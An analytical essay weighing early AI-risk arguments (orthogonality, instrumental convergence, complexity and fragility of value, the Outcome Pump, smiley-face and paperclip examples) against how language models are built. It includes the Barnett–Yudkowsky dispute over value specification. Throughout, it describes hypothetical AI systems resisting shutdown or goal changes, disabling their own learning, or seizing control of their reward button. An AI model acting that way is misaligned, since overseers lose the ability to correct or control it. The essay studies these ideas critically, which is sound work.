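# Early AI Risk Expectations That Fit Language Models Poorly

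## The early picture of advanced AI and how to score it

Between about 2000 and 2016, a small group of writers tried to work out what a superintelligence would be like and what would happen to people once somebody built one. A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The most influential writers were the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and, from 2014, Nate Soares, now president of the institute that Yudkowsky founded. They were reasoning about machines that did not exist. The most capable AI systems today are language models, neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions, solve tasks and use tools. These models look rather different from the machine in the early writings.

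### The writers and their method

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The institute reversed course within about three years because, according to its history, Yudkowsky came to see that aligning such a system with humane values would be a problem. Most of its research then shifted to that problem. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and from then until 2018 its research was largely foundational mathematics. MIRI now calls for a stop to AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem.

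The researchers preferred mathematics because nobody had an advanced system to experiment on, so they looked for difficulties that would remain whatever the system turned out to be. MIRI (2015) asked what we would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler, say with lots of computing power and very simple goals. In 1950 Claude Shannon had described perfect chess play as a search through every legal continuation of the game. No computer could carry out that search, but the description made clear what a practical chess program was approximating. MIRI wanted an equivalent description for a safe superintelligence, and kept only those problems that were open to mathematical work, that ordinary AI research was likely to neglect, and that people could not safely leave to the machine itself. The headings in Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence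 with Human Interests* include realistic world-models, decision theory and value specification, the problem of giving a machine a usable function that separates good outcomes from bad ones.

A fair judgment of this programme should consider that MIRI, in its 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach*, declined to distinguish between types of AI software or to make strong claims about how quickly superintelligence would come. It should also consider that in *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced a second agenda, on machine learning systems, which was to take about half of its time.

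### The machine they had in mind

The early picture of advanced AI grew from an idea published in 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently clever machine could raise its own intelligence, and that each gain would help it make more, until people could no longer keep up. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues started from this "intelligence explosion" in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

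Yudkowsky's version of it was the seed AI, which he defined in an early mailing-list message as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and the architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can invent nanotechnology. The starting program could be modest, and *Seed AI*, a page on the community site LessWrong, which grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, gives it only "a minimal intelligence". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated a single seed AI as his default scenario.

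Yudkowsky described an advanced AI as having three parts: a model of the world as it is, an image of the world as the system is to make it, and a procedure that picks whichever action the model predicts will lead from one to the other. A mind that aims at a wet sponge and has learned that water wets sponges will put the sponge in water. If it falsely believes that fire wets sponges, it will set the sponge on fire. He also gave a numerical example in which intermediate steps get all their value from the final goal, through the system's predictions about what leads to it. Action A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has 8.94, so the system chooses A, and the difference of 14.81 is A's value as a target for further planning. An event E with an 83% chance of bringing about A then has a value of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. When the outcome that A leads to loses value, E's value falls too,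 to 8.35 in his example.

Economists typically represent preferences with a utility function U, which assigns every possible outcome a number, higher for more preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an action a is the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) is the probability of o if the system does a. An explicit utility maximizer contains such a function and searches for the action with the highest expected utility.

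The usual assumption was that programmers would supply the utility function. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a MIRI chapter, discussed the proposal to program an AI's goal system with what humans want before the AI improves itself beyond human control. The timing mattered because a system that already has a goal has reason to keep anyone from altering it, since a changed successor would stop pursuing that goal. A mistake in the first version might therefore be permanent. Muehlhauser and Helm added in a footnote that they meant a future architecture with a utility function over states of the world, not the reinforcement learning agents of their day, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward.

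This picture is easy to oversimplify. Yudkowsky warned that his diagram of goals and choices resembled an AI's thoughts about as closely as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind, and that a box labelled "Goal B" need not correspond to any data structure. He thought programmers could in theory teach a well-built system its ethics by answering questions about hypothetical cases, from which it would generalize. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described general intelligence as a complex supersystem of specialized, interdependent processes, which is hard to reconcile with talk of one small algorithm. Still, the early picture emphasized design by hand. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, recalls that the AIs in Yudkowsky's blog posts of the 2000s were hand-coded, each with its own architecture, and that he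 was for years highly sceptical of neural networks, a mistake he has since admitted.

### How developers make a language model

In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect an enormous amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token probability p, its penalty is −log p, which is close to zero for a confident correct guess and about 6.9 (in natural logarithms) for a token it rated at one in a thousand. An algorithm then shifts each of the network's billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens, without anyone programming in facts, grammar or goals.

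The resulting network mostly just continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. So developers then put it through several stages of post-training. In instruction tuning, they train the network on sample requests paired with good answers, using the same penalty as before.

The next stage is training on ratings. People, or another model that applies written guidelines, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a separate scoring network r, commonly by modelling the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). They then train the language model to produce answers that score well, usually while limiting how much it changes from its earlier version.

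A further stage of training is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) compares this to the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people often find strange. The article argues that imitation pushed the first language models towards human-like behaviour, and that training for correct results may pull later ones away from it.

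Finally, developers can use the model as an agent. Ordinary software runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a file edit, the software executes the command and adds the result to the text, and the model writes its next step. The task is a request in everyday language.

| | Early design | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A small program with the right structure | A network with billions of weights and a vast store of human text |
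| Source of goals | A utility function from the programmers | Examples, ratings and task success in training, then a request in words |
| Order | Goals first, high capability afterwards | Broad knowledge first, most shaping of behaviour afterwards |
| Choice of action | Search for the highest expected utility | One token after another from learned probabilities, sometimes after long written reasoning |
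| Improvement | The system rewrites its own code | Developers train a successor, with whatever help existing models give |

The change of order is probably the most important of these departures. The early plan required people to state human values for a machine that did not yet understand anything, whereas developers of language models begin seriously shaping behaviour only once the network can already discuss human values at length.

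The table also makes the break look cleaner than it is. The scoring network from the ratings stage assigns numbers, as a utility function does, but it grades answers rather than states of the world, and the finished model does not use it when it runs. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks brings back some of the optimization that imitation left out. Although the design contains no utility function, training might still produce something like one inside the network, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

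### Two theses and three expectations

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the standard wording of two theses that run through the early work. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it can have. A superintelligence could therefore have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal, and its intelligence would not by itself lead it to a better one. Bostrom noted that the thesis is about what is logically possible and does not imply that it is easy to give a machine a chosen goal.

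Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources, preserving themselves and keeping their goals intact, because those means are useful for many different final goals. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, gives the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off because it can't win games while it is off.

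According to AI Frontiers, the classic arguments use a stronger form of orthogonality, in which an AI's goal is like a random draw from all possible goals. Bostrom's definition includes no claim about how likely different goals are. He did write in the same paper that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but that claim is about difficulty and needs its own evidence.

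It leads to the first of the three expectations that fit language models poorly:

- Human values have no short description, so representing them in a machine well enough to separate good outcomes from bad would be very hard.
- Advanced AI systems would be explicit utility maximizers, or would turn themselves into such maximizers, because an agent whose choices fit no utility function can be led into sure losses (the coherence argument).
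- Capability would arrive suddenly, from a small core algorithm that improved itself, as Yudkowsky maintained against the economist Robin Hanson in a 2008 exchange that MIRI published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

### Rules for scoring

A sentence in an old text about AI may be a prediction, an assumption or an illustration, and only a false prediction counts against its author's foresight. *Creating Friendly AI* puts all three close together. Yudkowsky compared designing a safe AI to designing a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks. Like the engineer, he advised designers to prepare for a takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, that lasts weeks or hours. Slow progress would not refute that advice, which was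 a precaution. But he also made a prediction when he wrote that he thought an ultrarapid takeoff was "actually the most likely scenario".

One assumption on the same list is that the AI lacks the skill to rewrite its own goals and consists of neural networks that are opaque to themselves. This is fairly close to a present-day language model, but Yudkowsky considered it an easy case that designers should not rely on.

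Illustrations should be judged even less strictly. Omohundro's chess robot and Yudkowsky's story of a wish-granting machine asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building each illustrate an argument, and neither was a forecast. If an illustration resembles no real system, the argument behind it may still hold, but it becomes less persuasive.

Scoring a claim also depends on which systems it covers. Bostrom focused mainly on a hypothetical superintelligence with instrumental reasoning far beyond any human's, and chatbots provide only indirect evidence about it. Other claims cover the systems that come before superintelligence, so they can be tested directly against language models.

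Four verdicts cover the cases that arise. An expectation has failed if evidence contradicts it as its author originally stated it. It is reframed if its defenders have changed the claim or now give a different argument for the same conclusion. It is untested if the circumstances it describes have not yet occurred, and supported if the evidence bears it out. Collier gives a good example of reframing. Yudkowsky and Soares now argue that AIs will have alien values because developers grow them through training instead of crafting them. Collier points out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006 while assuming that people would craft them. She takes this as a sign that the thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence". That may be too harsh, since both arguments could be sound, but the newer one needs its own support, and the age of the older one doesn't provide it.

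The claim that "advanced AI systems will contain an explicit utility function" can be read in two ways. As a forecast about the first machines to write essays, prove theorems and produce working software, it has failed, at least as a description of how developers build them. Omohundro's talk supports another reading. He allowed that the first systems might hold their goals implicitly, buried in some complicated algorithm, and expected them to make those goals explicit later as they improved themselves. No system has yet rewritten itself to the extent he described, so on that reading the claim is untested. Only writers who stated this qualification when they made the claim, as Omohundro did in 2008, should be scored on the second reading.

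## What was claimed about the complexity of human values

The expectation that human values would be hard to represent in a machine starts from Yudkowsky's argument, made from 2007 onwards, that no single short principle captures everything people care about. If one did, programmers could write it down and make it the machine's goal. Yudkowsky and Soares drew several further conclusions about how hard it would be to build a safe superintelligence, and critics and defenders have often conflated them.

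### The burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time with a probability that depends on what has just happened. If the user sets a 99% chance of a reset when a coin lands heads and a 1% chance when it lands tails, the odds of seeing tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1. In general, a future's final probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by its chance of avoiding a reset. The Pump has no mind and only makes some physically possible futures more likely than others.

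In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and their mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump does not accept English, so the user holds up a photograph of her, has the Pump's pattern-matching software pick out her whole body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air.

Yudkowsky gave no distances, so the ones used here are invented to show how the mechanism works. If each extra ten metres makes a future ten times more likely to escape a reset, then a future's weight is its ordinary chance multiplied by 10^(distance/10), and its share is that weight divided by the total weight of all futures.

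| Future | Ordinary chance | Distance | Weight | Share | Share once explosions are ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | about 95% | 0 m | 0.95 | 0.01% | 14% |
| She falls from a window | 5% | 20 m | 5 | 0.05% | 72% |
| A firefighter carries her out | 0.1% | 30 m | 1 | 0.01% | 14% |
| The gas main explodes | 0.0001% | 100 m | 10,000 | 99.93% | 0% |

The Pump makes the one-in-a-million explosion nearly certain because the explosion scores so well on distance. So the user adds a patch that makes a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials scatter too widely. In Yudkowsky's telling, the mother then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. With the numbers above, a fall is more likely than a rescue because falls are more common to begin with and a broken neck has no effect on distance. The user could forbid falls too, then the next bad future,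 and so on.

The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and futures in which the user presses it are almost certain to reset. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button. The safeguard has the same flaw as the wish, because it makes pressing the button unlikely without addressing the reasons someone might press it.

Distance fails because it leaves out most of what the user wants. The user wants the mother alive, and preferably unburned and not traumatized. The user would also prefer that the family dog survive, but not if saving it meant her death. Yudkowsky then raised harder cases, such as whether to save her if every copy of a Bach fugue would vanish as a result, or if she had a terminal illness and only eighteen months to live. He concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

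### How long a description human judgement needs

Yudkowsky measured the size of a morality by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A million repetitions of "ab" have a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program prints them all. The record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a high one, because the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the record itself. (Switching programming languages changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount.) Yudkowsky applied the measure to all the judgements a person would make about possible futures. He wrote that their complexity must be finite because the brain is finite, but it need not be small.

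The story of the burning building supports this claim less than it seems to, because a short program can produce a long list of exceptions. Yudkowsky compared the endless patches to teaching a machine arithmetic one fact at a time, with separate entries for fifteen plus fifteen and fifteen plus sixteen. A few lines of code can generate every sum, but someone who didn't know the rule for addition would face the same endless list. So the list alone doesn't show whether human values have a short rule behind them. The essay rules out two candidates for such a rule, happiness and reproductive fitness, mostly by assertion. I think the better evidence for complexity is that moral philosophers have long proposed short rules that most people reject on inspection.

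De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, challenges the claim more directly. He argues that human values have a generative rational structure, so a machine could infer many of them from others it has already learned, without observing each one in behaviour. If he is right, a description of human values would be much shorter than a list of human judgements, though it could still be long.

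The length also depends on what information the program is given. K(V) is the length of the shortest program that produces human values V from nothing, and K(V | D) is the length of the shortest one that produces them using a large body of data D about people. K(V) could be enormous while K(V | D) is small, because the second program might amount to "study these people and work out what they value". Yudkowsky accepted this in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* (2017), a short page he wrote for an online reference work. He allowed that a simple program could in principle identify a very complex goal if it had the right inputs, but complained that nobody had proposed a realistic one. Complexity therefore rules out writing human values down by hand, but it does not determine whether a machine could learn them.

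### The dispute over smiling faces

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training fairly simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then hard-wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than any person could and would not mistake molecular smiley faces for them.

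Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), answered with a story about army researchers who train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They have 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, and train on half of each. The network classifies the other half perfectly, then does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network has learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky said that the story might not be true and that he had never found its source.

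A counting argument underlies the parable. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept sorts every image into "yes" or "no", which makes 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled example eliminates only half of the remaining concepts, so a learner with no prior leaning towards some concepts over others would need a label for every possible image. Any real learner relies on such a leaning, called its inductive bias. Given three smiles marked as positive and eight frowns, cats and vehicles marked as negative, "human smile" and "anything smile-shaped" fit the data equally well, so the data alone don't determine whether the machine will classify a molecular smiley face as positive.

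This argument is correct, but it applies equally to cats and tanks, and machines do learn to recognize cats. It shows that success depends on inductive bias without showing that the bias will be wrong. Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect trouble with values in particular. He argued that we exclude the molecular smiley face from "smile" because of what we want the machine to do, so the boundary of the concept depends on the rest of our values. New technology also raises cases that old examples don't cover. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, for example, would not settle whether it is murder to switch off life support for a patient with severe brain damage.

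He concluded that the real problem of building a friendly AI "is one of communication", meaning that programmers must convey the boundaries of a category like "good" during the AI's childhood, before it is powerful. He mocked the idea of doing this by training a neural network on labelled examples, and likened it to making a chess program by training a network on winning and losing games. The comparison is much weaker now, because AlphaZero learned chess by training a network on games against itself, although it also searched through possible moves.

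At the end of the essay, Yudkowsky also objected that smiles would be the wrong goal even if the machine's concept covered exactly the facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. A weak machine could then produce smiles only by pleasing people, but a superintelligence would wire faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. Better recognition, which was Hibbard's defence, would not prevent this.

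### Soares on learning values

MIRI's *New report* (2015) presented Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* (2015) as the last of six papers describing the institute's research agenda. Soares considered having AI systems learn values instead of having people write them down, and he was more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky had been. He pointed out that nobody can write by hand a rule that picks out cats in a video, yet programmers can train a system to do it, and values might be similar.

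He kept the objection to simple goals and put it in geometric terms. Suppose a goal counts human-shaped objects that appear happy, regardless of their size or moral worth. As an illustration, a machine could turn a thousand tonnes of material into about 14,000 people weighing 70 kilograms each, or into a billion one-gram dolls with painted smiles, which would score far higher. The count seems like a good measure because nearly everything that looks happy in ordinary experience is a person of roughly human size. But nothing in the goal keeps an optimizer within that familiar region of possibilities, and optimizers tend to push anything missing from their goals to an extreme. According to a footnote in the paper, Hibbard acknowledged this flaw in his proposal in 2012.

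Soares also cited a real case in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm's solution used the circuit board's tracks as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby machines. If the algorithm had run in a simulation containing only the features people thought relevant, it would have produced an ordinary oscillator.

Training on labelled outcomes raised three problems that he considered open:

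- **Keeping the learning process in place.** Like any system that already has a goal to protect, one that values smiling dolls has a reason to remove the part of itself that learns.
- **Keeping the goal attached to the world.** Suppose programmers define diamond in terms of carbon atoms, and the system then adopts a physics of protons, neutrons and electrons. It may no longer find any "carbon atoms" in its model, and so become indifferent between almost all outcomes.
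- **Noticing what the examples leave open.** A cautious system should ask its operators about dimensions that the data doesn't cover. But it might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another about elevation before it asks whether happy-looking people need brains.

In a 2017 talk, Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom from *Fantasia* as an example. Mickey tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the room floods. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes Soares's comment that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic". The first difficulty Soares named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares then divided the critical work into designing a good process for learning values and ensuring that the part of the system that chooses actions pursues the function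 this process produces.

### Five claims that are often run together

These writings bear on five different claims:

- Human values are complex, in the sense that they have no short description.
- A superintelligence could not predict what humans value.
- Programmers could not obtain a usable function for human values in time.
- It is hard to install such a function as the goal a system actually pursues.
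- A small error in the function would be disastrous.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is the main source for complexity, and Soares took it over as an assumption.

None of the texts supports the claim that a superintelligence could not predict human values. Soares wrote that a system smart enough to work out what people intended would still not be compelled to do it. He compared this to humans, who learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and kept using contraceptives. Yudkowsky also disowned the claim in a note he added to his 2007 essay in 2024. *Magical Categories* comes closest to the claim because it discusses communication, but it is about what programmers can convey to a young system, not what a mature one could find out.

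Several texts support the claim that a usable function would be hard to obtain in time, though usually in a softened form. Yudkowsky's 2008 remarks on communication make sense only if he thought this step was hard. Soares called it "difficult if not impossible" to specify values correctly by hand, and treated learning them as unsolved. The words "in time" come partly from the early picture of a machine that programmers must get right before it improves itself beyond their control, and partly from a guess about when machines would understand language. Barnett found a 2010 exchange in which someone suggested that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky answered "Well said." If he meant it, he expected little time between a machine that could discuss human values and one that nobody could correct.

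Soares is the better source on the difficulty of installing the function. His contraceptive example, his worry about a system that removes its own learning process, and the second half of his 2017 division all concern this difficulty. The MIRI slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care" does too. In 2008, Yudkowsky had instead emphasized the difficulty of conveying what we mean, which he called the real difficulty, and wrote that novices see the problem as coercing an AI.

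### Whether a small error would be disastrous

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a small error in passing on human values could make the future nearly worthless. He wrote that a future not shaped by a goal system with a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He described three minds, each with nearly all of human value but one part missing. The first lacks boredom and replays its single best experience forever. The second has the feelings of discovery, love and friendship without discovering anything or knowing anyone. The third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so it can't enjoy them. He added that some losses would leave the future worthwhile, and that his argument required only that more than one kind of loss would not.

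He left the defence of the thesis to his earlier posts, saying that it relied on three-quarters of what he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Soares used the thesis in 2015 but put the case for it outside the scope of his paper. The argument therefore needs some reconstruction:

1. Human value has several parts, and the loss of some single parts would ruin everything.
2. The system's goal will differ from human values in at least one such part.
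3. The system will optimize so hard that its goal and human values, which agree in familiar situations, come apart.
4. Once they come apart, the outcome will be about as good for us as a random arrangement of matter, which is to say worthless.
5. Nobody will be able to correct or restrain the system.

Whether omitting one value from a machine's goal ruins the future depends on how the values combine. Suppose a machine must divide 100 units of resources among ten goods, but its goal omits one of them. If the value of a future is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, the ideal division gives each good 10 units and scores 31.6. The machine gives 11.1 units to each of the nine goods in its goal and scores 30.0, a loss of about 5%. If value is the product of the ten amounts, the same division scores zero, though the machine optimizes equally hard in both cases. Consciousness plausibly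 works like a factor in a product, since nothing can be enjoyed if nobody is conscious. Many other values look more like terms in a sum, so losing one would be bad but not catastrophic. Even a sum offers little protection, though, if the missing term can fall far below zero, as suffering can.

Yudkowsky's own writing is mixed on this point. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, though he called making any such list a fool's errand. He wrote that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three, which would allow it to differ from us quite a lot in other ways.

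The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the argument in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). He repeats the researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's three minds are rather specific kinds of "slightly different", which bears on the premise that a system's errors will affect something vital. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky claimed more generally that if you start mutating an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result falls off rapidly. That is believable for a computer program, where one wrong character can break the whole program, but a system that learns from examples doesn't err by changing random bytes, and its errors could be much milder or much worse.

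Carlsmith describes extremal Goodhart as the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for the premises about optimization. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people start aiming at it. The extremal version concerns cases far outside the range where anyone checked the measure. A slightly wrong utility function may agree closely with the right one over the futures we normally consider. But a superintelligence searches a vastly larger space, and the future that scores highest there on the wrong function might have a score on the right one that we can't predict from the first. If so, we should expect that future to be no better than one picked at random from the space.

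Carlsmith notes that this argument isn't conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. That leaves a large gap. The expected outcome is no better than random only if the two functions are unrelated at the extreme, which is a much stronger claim than that they agree less well there. In the example with square roots, maximizing the wrong function still achieves 95% of the possible value. Hibbard's smiles and Soares's dolls are convincing examples because those goals omit nearly everything people care about, so they are little help in judging a goal that omits one thing in ten.

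Carlsmith mainly tests the argument by applying it to people. Some of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with a life of perfect simulated experience. If they still held that view on reflection, then by the standard of *Value is Fragile* they would ruin the future as thoroughly as a machine that maximizes paperclips. Classical utilitarians might disagree about which kind of pleasure is best, and each faction would regard the others' ideal universe as worthless. Taken far enough, the argument implies that each of us should trust nobody else with great power, and perhaps not even our own future selves.

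One reply is that people would converge on similar values if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has defended. He thinks that a great many people would produce a far better outcome than paperclips. If so, some differences in values are harmless even under extreme optimization, and a defender of the argument has to explain why an AI's differences would be of another kind. The obvious explanation is that AIs may differ from us much more than we differ from each other, but then the argument depends on the size of the difference and no longer shows that a small one is enough.

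*I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a reply in the online discussion of the essay, argues that people do not carry a set of true values in their heads for a machine to copy, so any account of what someone values depends on choices about how to interpret them. On that view, it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to get someone's values exactly right, and an argument about small departures from "exactly right" needs a different starting point.

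The remaining premise is that nobody can restrain the system. Carlsmith argues that much of the fear comes from imagining a single agent that takes control of everything and optimizes without limit, which would be alarming whoever the agent was. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because no one person has that much power. He does not think having many AIs would solve the problem by itself. If they all had worthless goals and all the power, they could bargain with each other and leave people out. Still, he thinks the danger depends on how power is distributed as well as on how accurate the AIs' values are.

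In a later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that long-term goals are fragile under extreme optimization, but denies that developers need to give a machine such goals. They could instead aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. He compares recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with producing the most cat-like image possible. A slightly wrong concept of "cat" is usually good enough for recognizing one, but may fail badly when used to produce the image. Refusing a forbidden action is more like recognition, so it should tolerate more error. He has seen no argument that this kind of obedience is as fragile as *Value is Fragile* took human values to be, though he thinks relying on it in machines smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

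Yudkowsky has also moved away from the near miss. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares, doesn't rely heavily on the old fragility thesis, because current technology is too crude to get even that close. He now expects a system's goals to be roughly right on its training data and far off elsewhere. The original thesis remains untested, since no machine has had the power to optimize the future for anything.

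## Whether language models solved value specification

In October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that developers were well on the way to solving value specification and that MIRI should change its mind. The resulting dispute with Yudkowsky and his colleagues was still going a year later. Much of it was about who had said what in 2007 or 2016, but the more useful part was about how much of the value specification problem remains once people can ask a machine which outcomes are good.

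### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett distinguished a machine that understands human values from a function that people can use. A machine that merely understands them might lie about them or say nothing. A usable function gives a verdict on any outcome that someone puts to it, so a programmer could in principle make it another machine's goal. His argument has five steps:

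1. MIRI's writers treated two problems as hard: specifying a function that matches human judgements of outcomes, and getting a machine to care about maximizing it.
2. A function is good enough for the first problem if it judges about as well as an ordinary person.
3. People can ask GPT-4 which outcomes are good, and it answers openly and at close to that level.
4. GPT-4 also generally does what its users mean, even where their literal words would allow something else.
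5. The first problem is therefore proving easier than MIRI's writers made it sound, and they should now think alignment somewhat easier than they did.

He did not claim that anyone had finished solving the first problem, or that GPT-4 cares about human values.

The documents support the first step fairly well. Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky illustrated why alignment should be expected to be hard with a fable about programmers who give a machine the wrong utility function. Barnett also disputed the usual reading of the slogan about the genie that knows but doesn't care. In the essay behind the slogan, Rob Bensinger of MIRI described programmers who write a seed AI's goal before they understand human values themselves. The mature system understands those values but keeps maximizing the flawed goal.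 Telling the seed to adopt better values once it is clever enough doesn't help, because somebody would have to turn that instruction into code too. On Barnett's reading, the genie is too faithful to its goal and ignores the intention behind it, which is at least partly a problem of specification.

The second step is more doubtful. Barnett defended it by citing the 2007 essay on wishes, which refers to the judgements "you would make" and locates them in a finite human brain. Yudkowsky had also proposed that a machine should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, but Barnett took this as an aspiration for an ideal world, not the minimum for survival. Yudkowsky's statement that he would settle for an AI that doesn't kill everyone gives this reading some support. However, Barnett also described value specification as the problem of finding a utility function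 "that can be optimized safely". A function could agree with ordinary people about nearly every case they ever consider and still be unsafe to optimize. Barnett was therefore using two standards, and GPT-4 might meet only the easier one, which is agreement with ordinary people.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that at no point since 1996 had he expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a human would approve of. In theory, he considers prediction straightforward but shaping preferences hard. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might well need good bearings but was never impossible for lack of them. He granted that MIRI had not foreseen GPT-4, and so had not worded its older explanations to prevent this misreading.

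In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the 2007 essay saying that people were misrepresenting it. If the essay had been about what AIs can't do, he wrote, its main example would have been an AI, and the Outcome Pump isn't one. In a comment, he added that the essay concerns how much information somebody has to get into a system's preferences, say "13,333 bits or whatever". He considered anything from a hundred bits to a billion roughly the same problem. The essay doesn't address how hard that work is, and its argument is compatible with people entering 13,333 yes-or-no answers by hand.

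This refutes the popular argument that language models proved MIRI wrong by understanding human values. But Barnett had said in his essay that he was not making that argument, and he complained that Yudkowsky was answering someone else. The figure of 13,333 bits also helps Barnett in one respect, because if entering the bits might be easy, the complexity of value is not by itself a reason to think alignment is hard.

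Barnett then argued that a usable function makes the target short to describe. The machine would need to care only about the output of that function, which a programmer can refer to in a line of code, rather than about something as intricate as human values. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because something physical has to compute it. Suppose the function is a person who presses a button when things go well. A system that experiments to find out what controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. This is a good objection, but in making it Yudkowsky concedes that the content of the function might no longer be the bottleneck.

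In the discussion of Barnett's essay, one defender of MIRI's position argued that beliefs are much easier to get right than preferences because reality "bites back" at false beliefs. A flaw in reasoning that makes a system worse at psychology will probably make it worse at economics and biochemistry too, so training on almost any task helps to remove the flaw. Caring less about human welfare doesn't make a system worse at astrophysics. A critic answered that developers choose what training penalises. If half of the training examples reward decent behaviour, then training penalises bad behaviour as much as false beliefs. The critic is right that developers can use training to push on behaviour as hard as they like. But the defender was worried that two systems with different goals can behave identically during training, and this worry is about what a model does with the values it can state.

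### The cauldron and over-literal obedience

About a year after his essay, Barnett wrote that he had been careless with his wording, and he restated the point without the idea of a usable function. He said that around 2015, people on LessWrong commonly expected developers to build a general AI by giving it a goal, which it would follow to the letter. The goal would be subtly wrong, and the results could be catastrophic. In the familiar example, an AI told to make as many paperclips as it can sacrifices everything else to that goal. Language models mostly do what the user had in mind, so Barnett considers the old failure a poor match for the general AI systems that developers built.

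The restatement is harder to answer because it is about what models do, not what they understand. It has exceptions. Earlier chatbots often wrote rhyming poems when asked for ones that didn't rhyme, and a model asked for its best answer may give one that merely sounds good. But these are small failures of competence or habit, unlike the broom flooding the room.

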